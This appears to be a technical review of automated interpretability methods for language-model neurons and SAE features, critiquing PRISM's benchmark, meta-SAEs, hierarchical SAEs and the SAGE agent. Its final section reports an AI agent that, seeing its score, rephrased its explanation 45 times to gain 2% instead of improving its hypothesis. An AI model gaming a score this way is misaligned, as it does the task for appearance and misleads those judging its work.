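The benchmark covers 59 neurons or features from GPT-2 Small and 60 from each of three other models, spread over an early, a middle and a late layer. PRISM gets two scores per feature, the highest and the average across its five explanations. Every other method supplies one explanation per feature.

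These baselines differ from model to model. GPT-Explain is the paper's name for the explanations that OpenAI published for GPT-2 XL in 2023. For Llama, one baseline generates many candidate explanations and keeps the one that a specially trained scorer rates highest. MaxAct is a simple pipeline that generates an explanation from the five texts, out of 10,000, that activate the feature most. The output-centric explanations also use information about how a feature changes the model's output.

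| AUC | GPT-2 XL, neurons | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | GPT-2 Small, SAE features | Gemma 2, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | – | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Candidates ranked by a scorer | – | 0.59 | – | – |
| Neuronpedia | – | – | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Output-centric | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

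The table omits MaxAct on GPT-2 XL because the published entry is identical to the one for GPT-2 Small, almost certainly because of a copying error. The share of positive MADs next to it is 11.86%, which matches 7 out of 59 but no whole number out of 60.

On neurons, the best of PRISM's five explanations scores well above every baseline. The average score of the five is level with GPT-Explain's on GPT-2 XL and slightly below those of all three baselines on Llama. Whether PRISM improves on a single explanation therefore depends on whether it is judged by its best explanation or by the average.

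On SAE features, even the best of PRISM's five explanations gives little or no advantage. It ties with the output-centric explanation on GPT-2 Small, and on Gemma only PRISM's own average scores lower. Its 95% confidence interval on Gemma, 0.45 to 0.62, includes chance. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than SAE features.

That conclusion contradicts Paulo and colleagues' earlier finding that explanations of SAE features are far more accurate than explanations of neurons. Paulo and colleagues showed their judge real passages, whereas PRISM's test has a language model write ten passages meant to activate the feature. This could account for much of the disagreement, because a feature that responds only to a particular word or construction may stay inactive on all ten. The percentile rule could also have given the explainer poor examples for the rarest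 SAE features.

The average of 0.43 on Gemma needs a separate explanation, because its whole confidence interval (0.39 to 0.46) is below 0.5, the score a useless explanation should get. One possible cause is a difference in length between the generated passages and the controls. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a thousand regardless of subject. A control passage of 512 tokens then has a 40% chance of activating it, but a generated passage of 60 tokens has only a 6% chance. An irrelevant explanation would then get an AUC of about 0.34. Using controls of the same length and style as the generated passages would remove the problem.

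### How much comes from having five tries

Choosing the best of five explanations inflates the score, just as it does in a tree search. With ten concept passages and 1,000 controls, the AUC of an irrelevant explanation has a standard error of about 0.09. The best of five such explanations would score about 0.61 on average if the errors were independent.

A check by the PRISM team shows that the real advantage is at least that large. They gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five explanations written for other neurons. The average AUC was 0.52, close to chance, but the best of five reached 0.65. Taking the best of five was enough for unrelated explanations to match GPT-Explain's 0.64. In a related check, the team replaced the activating excerpts with random ones before writing the explanations, and the best of five scored 0.68.

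PRISM's 0.85 on these neurons is still higher than 0.65, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, so its explanations do contain information about the neurons. The comparison with GPT-Explain is less certain. With reassigned explanations, taking the best score instead of the average raised the result from 0.52 to 0.65, a gain of 0.13. If five tries gave GPT-Explain the same gain, it would reach 0.77, and PRISM's lead would shrink from 0.21 to 0.08. This is a rough estimate, since the gain depends on how much the explanations differ from one another.

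The same weakness affects the share of positive MADs even more. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five explanations had a positive MAD for 92% of neurons, compared with 65% for GPT-Explain. But if five explanations each had an independent 50% chance of a positive MAD, at least one would be positive for 97% of neurons.

The average is not an entirely fair measure of PRISM either. A monosemantic neuron doesn't need five explanations, and one cluster without a clear theme lowers the average even if the other four explanations are excellent. A better comparison would also generate five explanations with each baseline, then choose each method's best explanation on one set of generated passages and score it on another. The scorer that ranks candidates for Llama already does something similar, because it chooses before the test.

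PRISM's advantage seems to depend partly on the number of clusters. On GPT-2 XL, the single explanation produced with one cluster had an AUC of 0.75. With three clusters, the best score was 0.82 and the average was 0.69. With ten, the best rose to 0.88 and the average fell to 0.61. The team describes this as a trade-off: more clusters give sharper explanations of some patterns but split others into redundant pieces.

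The result for one cluster is the most informative because it involves neither several components nor a choice among them. It is higher than GPT-Explain's 0.64, although the confidence intervals overlap, and higher than the average of 0.65 for five clusters. Half of PRISM's lead over GPT-Explain is therefore present before any clustering and must come from other differences between the pipelines, such as the choice of excerpts, the instructions or the explainer.

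The scores also depend heavily on which model writes the ten test passages. The team repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with three other writers and left the explanations unchanged:

| Writer of the test passages | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | GPT-Explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

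Kopf and colleagues describe the scores with the other models as slightly lower and the ranking of the methods as unchanged. But a fall from 0.85 to 0.58 is large, and the ranking holds only for the best of five. PRISM's average is below GPT-Explain's with all three of the other writers. With Qwen3 32B, the confidence interval for the best of five is 0.46 to 0.69, so that score can't be distinguished from chance.

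Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote PRISM's explanations, and it may be better than other models at guessing what its own short phrases refer to. This cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-4 wrote GPT-Explain's explanations and their score fell too. Changing the model that wrote the explanations had little effect when Gemini still wrote the test passages. Qwen3 32B's explanations scored as well as Gemini's, and DeepSeek R1's scored 0.79 for the best and 0.61 for the average.

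None of these experiments tests whether several explanations cover more of what activates a feature than one does, which is the main reason for having several. Four useless explanations and one accurate one give a high best-of-five score, whether the feature has one topic or five. A direct test would take new activating passages and compare how many match at least one of the five explanations with how many match the single explanation. It would also need similar passages that don't activate the feature, because five loose explanations match a lot of text.

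### Varied inputs with one effect

The output-centric row in the benchmark uses explanations based on a feature's effects on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues take this approach in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) because a feature's role in a model depends both on what activates it and on how it affects the output. One of their methods, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Another, TokenChange, raises the feature's activation while the model runs and records which tokens become much more likely.

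A feature with varied inputs can have a single effect because of the way it enters the computation. When SAE feature $i$ fires with activation $z_i$, it contributes $z_i w_i$ to the activations, where $w_i$ is its direction. The model computes the score of each possible next token $t$ with a vector $u_t$. If one ignores the rescaling that models apply before this step, the feature's direct contribution to the score is

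$$z_i\,(u_t \cdot w_i)$$

The topic of the passage affects only $z_i$, so the feature promotes the same tokens in every activating passage, though with varying strength. Later layers also use the direction in ways that can vary with the context, so the indirect effects may still differ between topics.

The invented feature promotes "trust" in passages about banking, marriage and medicine. PRISM would probably put these topics into separate clusters, which would make the feature look polysemantic. An output-based explanation would name its one effect, promoting "trust". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability* reports a similar pattern in real features, where output-based explanations are often abstractions of input-based ones. In some cases, the two together give a meaning that neither gives alone.

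The work also shows that explanations based on activating passages can be poor guides to a feature's effects. An input test checks whether text written to fit the explanation activates the feature. In an output test, the researchers steer the model by raising the feature's activation while the model writes, then check whether the result fits the explanation. Explanations based only on activating passages do worse on the output test, and explanations that also use information about the feature's effects do best on both tests.

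Output-based explanations have an advantage for features that seem never to fire. These features have no known activating passages to cluster or show to an explainer, but the tokens their directions promote suggest what text might activate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this method to find inputs that activated such "dead" features in SAEs for Gemma 2.

PRISM's benchmark tests only the input side. Its output-centric baseline combines the two output methods with activating passages, and is the version that did best on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own input test. The baseline's score of 0.58 on Gemma, compared with 0.54 for PRISM's best, is therefore weak evidence for explaining features by their outputs. Neuronpedia scores highest on Gemma, and MaxAct, which uses only activating passages, also scores slightly higher than the output-centric baseline. These results weaken Kopf and colleagues'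 suggestion that alignment with outputs may be an advantage on Gemma.

### The polysemanticity score

PRISM also measures how much a feature's five explanations differ. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, and the polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity over the ten pairs. (The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.) The average is high if all five explanations name the same thing, in which case the feature counts as monosemantic, and low if they name unrelated things. A low polysemanticity score therefore means a polysemantic feature, although the paper uses the term the other way round at one point.

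The score measures average difference and does not count concepts. Suppose two explanations of the same concept have a similarity of $w$, two explanations of different concepts have a similarity of $c$, and $p$ is the share of the ten pairs that belong to the same concept. Then

$$\text{score} = c + (w - c)\,p$$

If five explanations are split 3/1/1 among three concepts, three of the ten pairs contain two explanations of the same concept, and the other seven contain explanations of different concepts. With $w = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, the score is $(3 \times 0.9 + 7 \times 0.3)/10 = 0.48$. The table gives other cases with $w = 0.9$.

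| Concepts | Split of the five explanations | Similarity across concepts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4/1 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 3/1/1 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2/2/1 | 0.3 | 0.42 |

A feature with two very different concepts can thus have the same score as a feature with three moderately different ones. The same two concepts can also score 0.66 or 0.54, depending only on how k-means divides the excerpts. The score could still help rank features by how varied their explanations are, but you would have to read the explanations to find out why a feature scored low.

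Vague explanations also distort the score. PRISM might describe two clusters about different subjects with a phrase such as "products or services with details", which would make the feature look more monosemantic than it is. Explanations for the Gemma features have the highest similarity of all four models in every layer tested, which Kopf and colleagues take as a sign of monosemanticity. But PRISM's explanations also scored lowest on these features, and a feature's five explanations can be similar even if all of them are wrong.

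The reverse can happen with Llama, whose similarities are low throughout and often close to those of explanations drawn at random from different features. The neurons may really be that varied, or the explainer may have found no clear pattern and described whatever each cluster happened to contain. PRISM's average AUC of 0.52 on Llama makes the second possibility hard to rule out.

A feature that responds to spelling can also get a misleadingly low score. One GPT-2 Small feature has an explanation about people's names containing "ib" and another about IBM and cystic fibrosis. "IBM" and "fibrosis" also contain "ib", so a single spelling pattern could account for both explanations. Because the clusters depend on subject matter, they would split that pattern across technology, medicine and people's names. For a feature that responds to spelling rather than meaning, neither the number of clusters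 nor their similarity measures how many concepts it carries.

The paper's main example, a neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, has a similar difficulty. PRISM finds several patterns for it, among them numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an" before certain nouns. All three explanations have an AUC of at least 0.98. But phrases such as "a week" and "a great time" are common in texts about time periods and personal experiences, so the neuron might respond mainly to the article. The high scores don't rule this out, because the generated passages about experiences contain articles too. Personal stories written without "a" or "an" would be a better test.

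### Human ratings and differences between layers

Seven doctoral or working students, none of them co-authors, helped check the polysemanticity score. Each received five clusters of 20 excerpts for each of eight features, wrote a short description of every cluster, and then rated how similar each feature's five descriptions were. The survey took 140 minutes on average.

Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's. For one polysemantic GPT-2 XL neuron, the average human similarity rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. For a GPT-2 Small feature, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.30. Two Gemma features that PRISM classified as monosemantic received human ratings of 0.90 and 0.80. The clusters of one clearly monosemantic Gemma feature all related to time and differed only in context.

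This is reasonable evidence that a language model and people describe given clusters in similar ways. It doesn't test the clusters themselves, since the participants saw only the groups that k-means had formed. The team chose the eight features as representative examples, and a random selection might include more doubtful cases. The rating scale is also open to interpretation, since the instructions use descriptions ranging from exclusivity to intelligence gathering and marijuana use as an example of a similarity of 6 out of 10.

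The polysemanticity scores show no consistent trend across layers, and the pattern varies between models and between neurons and SAE features. Explanation quality is somewhat more regular. The best-of-five AUC peaks in the middle layer for most of the models, but in Llama it is highest in the late layer. The benchmark covers only three layers per model, with about 20 features in each, so the evidence for a middle-layer peak comes from a single layer in each model. For GPT-2 XL, for example, the team scored explanations only from layers 0, 20 and 40.

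### A fixed number of clusters and rare concepts

Five clusters are too many for a feature with one concept and too few for a feature with eight. Extra clusters do little harm if the reader compares the explanations and notices that they repeat each other. Too few is worse, because the explainer has to describe a mixture of concepts, as it would without clustering. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed number of clusters, the explanations may miss some concepts, even the most salient ones.

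A rare concept can remain hidden even when there are fewer than five concepts in total. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between excerpts and their centres, so it may split a large cluster that has only one subject. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 excerpts are about time, 20 are about weddings, and there is one centre left to place. If the time excerpts are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ along the direction in which they vary most, splitting them reduces the total by roughly $500 \times 0.64\,s^2 = 320\,s^2$. Separating the weddings reduces it by about $19D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the two topics' centres. The weddings therefore get their own cluster only if $D$ is greater than about $4s$. Otherwise, the explainer receives two clusters about time, and the weddings are a small minority in one of them.

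The next step can remove that minority altogether, because the explainer receives only the 20 excerpts from each cluster that activate the feature most strongly. If the passages about weddings activate it less strongly than those about time, the explainer may not receive any of them. Sampling 20 excerpts at random from each cluster, or choosing those nearest to its centre, would make the explanation depend less on activation strength.

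*SPICE* (2026), a clustering method for image models, criticises earlier approaches for relying on manual choices such as a fixed number of concept clusters. Setting this number automatically would help most with features that have more than five concepts, or whose excerpts k-means divides in the wrong place. But any automatic rule needs a criterion for how different two groups must be to count as separate, and that criterion affects the count much as a penalty on components does.

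PRISM cannot find a concept that is missing from its sample, however many clusters it uses. If every passage about weddings activates a neuron too weakly to reach the top percentile, PRISM has no excerpt about weddings to explain. Sampling weaker activations gave poor results on GPT-2 XL. Explanations from the three lower quarters of the activation range had average scores between 0.53 and 0.56. Their best-of-five scores were between 0.69 and 0.74, not far above the 0.65 for explanations written for other neurons. Weak activations may contain few clear concepts, or sorting whole excerpts by subject may be the wrong way to find them.

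## Splitting a feature's direction into parts

PRISM depends on its sample of passages, but researchers can also split a feature's direction into parts without any text. They train a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) described the method in a forum post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR.

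### A sparse autoencoder for directions

A meta-SAE rewrites the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$ as a sum of a few meta-features:

$$w_i \approx c + \sum_j m_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad m_{ij} \ge 0$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction of meta-feature $j$, $c$ is a constant vector, and most of the weights $m_{ij}$ are zero. The training data are the first SAE's dictionary, with one example per feature.

Leask and colleagues started from an SAE with 49,152 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Their meta-SAE has only 2,304 meta-features, of which four on average are active for each feature. It has too few to store every direction separately, so it has to find directions that many features share. With these sizes, the average meta-feature is a part of about 85 features. Three of the published examples show what the parts look like:

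| Feature | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science; famous people; German; space and astronomy; words starting with a capital E; electricity |
| Rugby | Sports activities; sports leagues, activities and actions; Ireland; words starting with "R" |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

Some parts are what a person would list when asked about Einstein, but "words starting with a capital E" concerns only the spelling of his name. Similarly, the part for Californian cities doesn't describe Android itself. It probably reflects an association in the training text, since Google, which develops Android, has its headquarters in one of those cities.

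To label the meta-features, the team first had GPT-4o mini explain the ordinary features. For each meta-feature, the model then read the explanations and strongest examples of all the features that share it, and described what they had in common. In the test, GPT-4o mini read the explanations of one feature's meta-features and chose that feature's explanation from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly selected features, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was lenient because the four wrong options came from random features. Telling Einstein from Niels Bohr would be much harder than telling him from legal clauses. The test also compares explanations only with each other, so it doesn't check whether they predict when the feature fires.

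The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the directions. That is far more than chance would give, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. But almost half the variance is unexplained, and the unexplained part of the Einstein direction may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

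Most meta-features resemble features that an ordinary SAE of similar size learns from the model's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-features' directions with the nearest ones from such SAEs and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that many features in a large SAE are compositions of features in a smaller one, and they attribute this to the pressure towards sparsity. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, so that only one fires. The "blue square" feature is monosemantic, but its direction can still be split, so it isn't atomic.

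### Why the parts form a composition

A feature's direction describes what the feature adds when it fires. The encoder determines when it fires, and the meta-SAE receives no information about the encoder. Two features can therefore have the same parts but fire on different text.

Let $g$ and $p$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "German" and "physics", and suppose a feature has the direction $w = (g+p)/\sqrt{2}$. Its encoder projects the model's activations $h$ onto $w$, and the feature fires if the result exceeds a threshold, as in a JumpReLU SAE.

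| Passage about | $h$ | $h \cdot w$ | Fires at threshold 1 | Fires at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A German poet | $g$ | 0.71 | No | Yes |
| A British physicist | $p$ | 0.71 | No | Yes |
| Einstein | $g + p$ | 1.41 | Yes | Yes |

The feature is a composition at the higher threshold, where it activates only if both parts are present, and a union at the lower one, where either part is enough. The meta-SAE returns "German" and "physics" in both cases.

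Composition is still the more natural reading, because the feature adds all its parts every time it fires. A union feature, which fires on either concept, would wrongly add physics to the reconstruction of the German poet, and training penalises that error. If the feature fires only on Einstein, both parts belong in the reconstruction. So an Einstein feature's direction can split into "German" and "physics" without the feature firing on every German or every physicist.

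A union can also have a direction with only one part. The feature that promotes "trust" fires on three topics, but it might add only a direction related to trust, and a meta-SAE could then return a single meta-feature. Similarly, the three-topic feature would split into time, encryption and weddings only if its direction contained all three topics.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to assess a feature's direction separately from when it fires. It compares trained SAEs with baselines that keep either the directions or the activation patterns at or near random values. On automated interpretability, the baselines scored nearly as well as the trained SAEs (0.87 compared with 0.90). If this holds when the directions are random, a good explanation of when features fire is little evidence that their directions have meaningful parts. A meta-SAE trained on random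 directions would be a useful control.

### Testing the parts one at a time

Running text that contains only one of a feature's parts can show whether the feature needs them all. *Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features*, a forum post inspired by the work on meta-SAEs, tried a similar test. It used random features from the public Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model. For each feature, ChatGPT proposed five sub-components and wrote three phrases meant to activate each one. For the "physicist" sub-component of an Einstein feature, for example, a phrase might describe a man experimenting on optics and gravity in a laboratory. The post then measured how strongly the original feature fired on each of the 15 phrases.

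About 35% of the features fired on all five sub-components. Others fired mainly on a narrower subject than their label suggested. Feature 6772, labelled as historical and political context in Denmark, responded mostly to war, especially the German occupation in the Second World War. Around a third of the features never fired on any phrase. Many of these failures came from the phrases themselves. For instance, ChatGPT described curly braces instead of writing them. It remained unclear why feature 2779, labelled "statistical terms and variables related to research studies", didn't respond to regressions, correlations or p-values.

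A composed feature should not fire on its sub-components individually, but the post treats firing on every one of them as a clean decomposition. For example, a feature that fires only on Einstein should stay inactive on a phrase about a physicist entering a laboratory, so it would be among the features that never fired. A feature that fires on all five sub-components is more likely to represent a broad concept or a union of concepts. The results would be easier to interpret if the phrases ranged from one sub-component to all five combined.

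This was a small experiment on one layer of one model. The post doesn't report how many features it covered, but its author says more are needed. The sub-components came from ChatGPT rather than from the features' directions, so the results don't test the parts that a meta-SAE finds. The experiment also had no control phrases, so a feature that fires on a lot of text could appear to decompose cleanly.

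### Training against directions that split easily

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, treats an easily split direction as a warning that the feature blends unrelated contexts, and tries to prevent this during training. A meta-SAE trains alongside the main one and keeps trying to reconstruct its directions. The main SAE pays a penalty for each direction $w_i$ that the meta-SAE reconstructs well:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i - \hat{w}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

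The penalty is 1 if the reconstruction $\hat{w}_i$ is perfect and approaches 0 as the reconstruction gets worse. The constant $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls.

On layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, the average fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 51.6% of the features scored higher than their closest match in an ordinary SAE. Features also fired together less often, as measured by $\varphi$, the correlation between two features' firing patterns. The average size of $\varphi$ was 7.5% lower than in the baseline, an ordinary SAE. But Levinson also reports an average of about 0.00215 for four independently trained ordinary SAEs, compared with 0.00227 for the baseline. The reduction is only about 2% relative to the lower figure.

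In one example, a single feature in the ordinary SAE fired on both "too hot" and "me too", which makes it a union of two senses of "too". The new training produced a feature for each sense, but their fuzzing scores of 0.681 and 0.174 were both below the original feature's 0.727. The separation also can't be complete. The new features have correlations of 0.710 and 0.799 with the original. For features that fire this rarely, the square of the correlation is a lower limit on the share of the original's tokens that a new feature covers. The two therefore cover at least 50% and 64% of those tokens, which means both fire on at least 14% of them.

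When the penalty's weight was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, the features fired together more often than in the ordinary SAE, and reconstruction got worse. Levinson suggests that at this weight, the penalty separates directions that really do have something in common, and acknowledges that an Einstein feature may be a good use of a dictionary entry. An SAE that excluded every such feature would lose useful monosemantic features along with the blended ones.

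### Features that fire together

Hierarchical SAEs arrange features as parents and children, where the child should be a more specific version of the parent. A common way to find such pairs is to look for a feature that fires only when another one does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that features paired this way need not be related in meaning.

The main example is a feature for time in GPT-2 Small, which fires on words such as "today" and "morning". Three other features fire only when it does. Two are specialised versions of it, including one for Monday, but the third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature is only weakly active on those political words, but a test that counts any activation above zero doesn't distinguish weak activations from strong ones. Another feature has no clear meaning but fires on about 20% of all tokens,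 and many unrelated features fire only when it is active.

To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues also require the directions to agree. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect when the child fires. If the probe's direction is $d^*$, the score for a parent with direction $w_p$ and a child with direction $w_c$ is

$$S = \min(d^* \cdot w_c,\; d^* \cdot w_p)$$

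Both features must therefore point towards the child's concept. The political feature fails because the time feature hardly points that way.

Comparing directions alone can also mislead. A feature for numerical prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", was closer to the Monday probe than the time feature was, so a search based only on directions would have made "numerical prefixes" the parent of "Monday". The capital E among Einstein's parts may likewise come from spelling. Cao and colleagues therefore require both conditions, although some pairs in their own SAE still fail the second.

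Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, build a hierarchy in which each parent feature is closer to a union of its children. Their HSAE trains four SAEs of increasing size together and encourages each parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's. To check the hierarchy, they predict that a parent fires whenever at least one of its children does. For example, a general time feature has one child for daily timescales and another for longer ones. These children are narrower than their parent, and either one should be enough to make it fire, whereas Einstein's parts are broader than Einstein and describe him only in combination. However, a child sometimes fires when its parent doesn't.

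In this hierarchy, having several children does not indicate that a feature is polysemantic. A feature for time, for example, can have many children and still carry a single concept. Top-level features with several children scored slightly higher (2.49%) on automated interpretability than those with only one.

### What the number of parts depends on

Researchers choose the average number of parts before training. The meta-SAE uses a version of top-k that fixes the average number of active meta-features, so the average of four isn't a finding about GPT-2. The HSAE's average is also fixed, at 1.6 children per possible parent, because each level has twice as many features as the one above and 20% of the features have no parent.

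Differences in the number of parts are more informative within one meta-SAE. The Einstein feature has six parts and the Android feature has three, which suggests that the Einstein direction draws on more of the directions that features share. The higher count doesn't make the Einstein feature more polysemantic, since some of the extra parts concern spelling and others describe the same man. A larger dictionary of meta-features could also represent Einstein with a single part.

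To judge polysemanticity from the parts, one would have to measure which of them the model's activations contain in each activating passage. "German" and "physics" form a composition if both are present whenever the feature fires, but the feature is a union if some passages contain only "German" and others only "physics". This check would need a threshold for when a part counts as present, and parts with similar directions could be hard to tell apart. It would also miss any topic that appears in the passages but not in the feature's direction, such as banking, marriage and medicine for the "trust" feature.

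## Testing several hypotheses on new sentences

One way to tell a union from a composition is to run the model on text that contains only one of the parts. An agent can do this for any feature by writing a sentence, reading the feature's activation and then deciding what to try next. *SAGE*, released in November 2025, uses such an agent to consider several hypotheses about a feature at once and test each on new sentences.

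### From first hypotheses to a final explanation

SAGE starts from the ten passages on Neuronpedia that activate the feature most strongly. GPT-5 then plays four roles:

1. An explainer reads the passages and writes several hypotheses, at least one of them about text that should not activate the feature.
2. A designer writes a sentence that should activate the feature if a given hypothesis is right.
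3. The model under study processes the sentence, and an analyzer compares the feature's activation with the prediction. It can accept, reject or reword the hypothesis, or keep it and ask for a different sentence.
4. When no hypothesis is left open, or the turns run out, a reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence. It can ask for more tests up to three times, and then combines the accepted hypotheses into the final explanation.

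One feature from layer 23 of Qwen3-4B had the Neuronpedia description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". When SAGE tested this broad hypothesis, the feature stayed at zero on the second test sentence, which contained "won't", and on the tenth, which contained "don't". The final explanation covers only the ending of "can't", and adds that activation is moderate and occasionally spills over. If the strongest passages all contained "can't", they would fit both explanations, so sentences on which the feature stayed inactive were needed to tell the two apart.

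### Scores and cost

The evaluation covers ten random features from each of four layers in three models. For Qwen3-4B, the features come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of part of the model from that part's input. The only baseline is Neuronpedia's single explanation for each feature, also written by GPT-5.

Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the explanation alone that activate the feature to more than half its highest activation in the first ten passages. Predictive accuracy is the average simulation score on new passages. The table shows the published figures averaged over the four layers.

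| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Over all twelve layers, generative accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy rises only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain in generative accuracy is unsurprising because SAGE accepts a hypothesis when sentences written from it activate the feature, which is almost exactly what generative accuracy measures. Predictive accuracy is the more independent test because it uses text that SAGE did not write. Each published figure is based on only ten features and has no confidence interval.

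SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn. The paper describes a set-up with four initial hypotheses, but recommends ten after an experiment that varied the number. Increasing it from five to ten raised predictive accuracy from 0.648 to 0.664, and increasing it to fifteen added only 0.003.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared SAGE with their own agent, DAFI, on 100 Gemma features and found that a full SAGE run used 796,000 tokens per feature. At that rate, explaining every feature in an SAE with 16,000 features would take about 13 billion tokens.

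Their test also includes close negatives, which they call boundary prompts. If $A$ is the share of positive prompts that activate the feature and $B$ is the share of these boundary prompts that don't, the score is

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

SAGE scored 78.3%, while DAFI scored 91.4% and used slightly fewer tokens. The comparison gives DAFI an advantage because it receives this same score as feedback between rounds and returns the result of its best round.

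### When two hypotheses reveal a union

SAGE treats a feature as polysemantic if SAGE accepts several hypotheses for it that do not overlap. That isn't quite enough, because a feature that carries the single concept of time would pass with "clock time" and "the calendar", which do not overlap. The method also needs to test sentences that fit a generalisation of the accepted hypotheses but none of the hypotheses themselves. If sentences for each hypothesis activate the feature but these more general sentences do not, the feature is a union of separate concepts.

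For the three-topic feature, the tests might look like this:

| Sentence | What it tests | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| "The kettle takes four minutes." | Units of time | Active |
| "The app encrypts every message." | Encryption | Active |
| "The committee booked a room and ordered lunch." | Planning and arrangements | Inactive |

The first two results rule out a composition, because each topic activates the feature without the other. The third result counts against the vague explanation, "terms to do with planning and arrangements". The third sentence has to avoid time, encryption and weddings, because otherwise an activation could fit more than one description.

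If a feature doesn't fire on one test sentence, that is only weak evidence against a hypothesis, because a feature can miss text that fits its concept. Suppose "planning and arrangements" were correct but the feature fired on only half of the sentences that fit. Three fitting sentences in a row would then fail to activate it 12.5% of the time, and ten would fail only 0.1% of the time. SAGE's reviewer calls for at least two or three tests per hypothesis, which may be too few to reject a generalisation.

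In one of *SAGE*'s examples, a Gemma feature fires on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but not on "He turned the lock on the door." "Locking in code" covers all three languages, so it is one component with several instances.

A feature from layer 3 of Qwen3-4B looks more like a union. The first component of its explanation is the lowercase word "amnesty", and the second is the words "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The last three words all contain the letters "mst", but so do "Amsterdam" and "hamster", which don't activate the feature, so those letters alone don't explain the activations. The plural "hamstrings" doesn't activate the feature either, although it means nearly the same thing as "hamstring". The cause may therefore be how the model divides these words into tokens, and a pattern in the tokens could still connect all four words.

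SAGE can output more than one component for a feature that carries only one concept. For example, its explanation of one GPT-OSS feature has a component for the word "terrestrial" and another for weak activation on "aquatic" when both words appear in the same list. The second depends on the first, so it describes a side effect. SAGE's published prompts for the first hypotheses and for the final review do not include an instruction to test the common generalisation, and the paper does not report how many features turned out to be unions.

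### An agent that did not beat a single pass

The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built on Delphi's tools had similar abilities but a less favourable result. It worked on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with a 16,000-feature SAE, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all the explanations and wrote all but the human ones. The agent could write sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature, pairs that differed in one element, and cases designed to break its current hypothesis. On 27 features, it scored slightly below Delphi's one-pass explanations:

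| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one pass | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, roughly 70 to 300 times EleutherAI's estimate for a one-pass explanation by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In targeted runs on features that Delphi had explained badly, the agent sometimes did better. Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", while the agent correctly connected it with nouns about television. But the agent could see its score, and it often tried to raise the score instead of improving its hypothesis. It treated one feature as possibly polysemantic, tested four theories over five rounds, and then rephrased its explanation 45 times, trying to improve its score by 2%. A simple script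 that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

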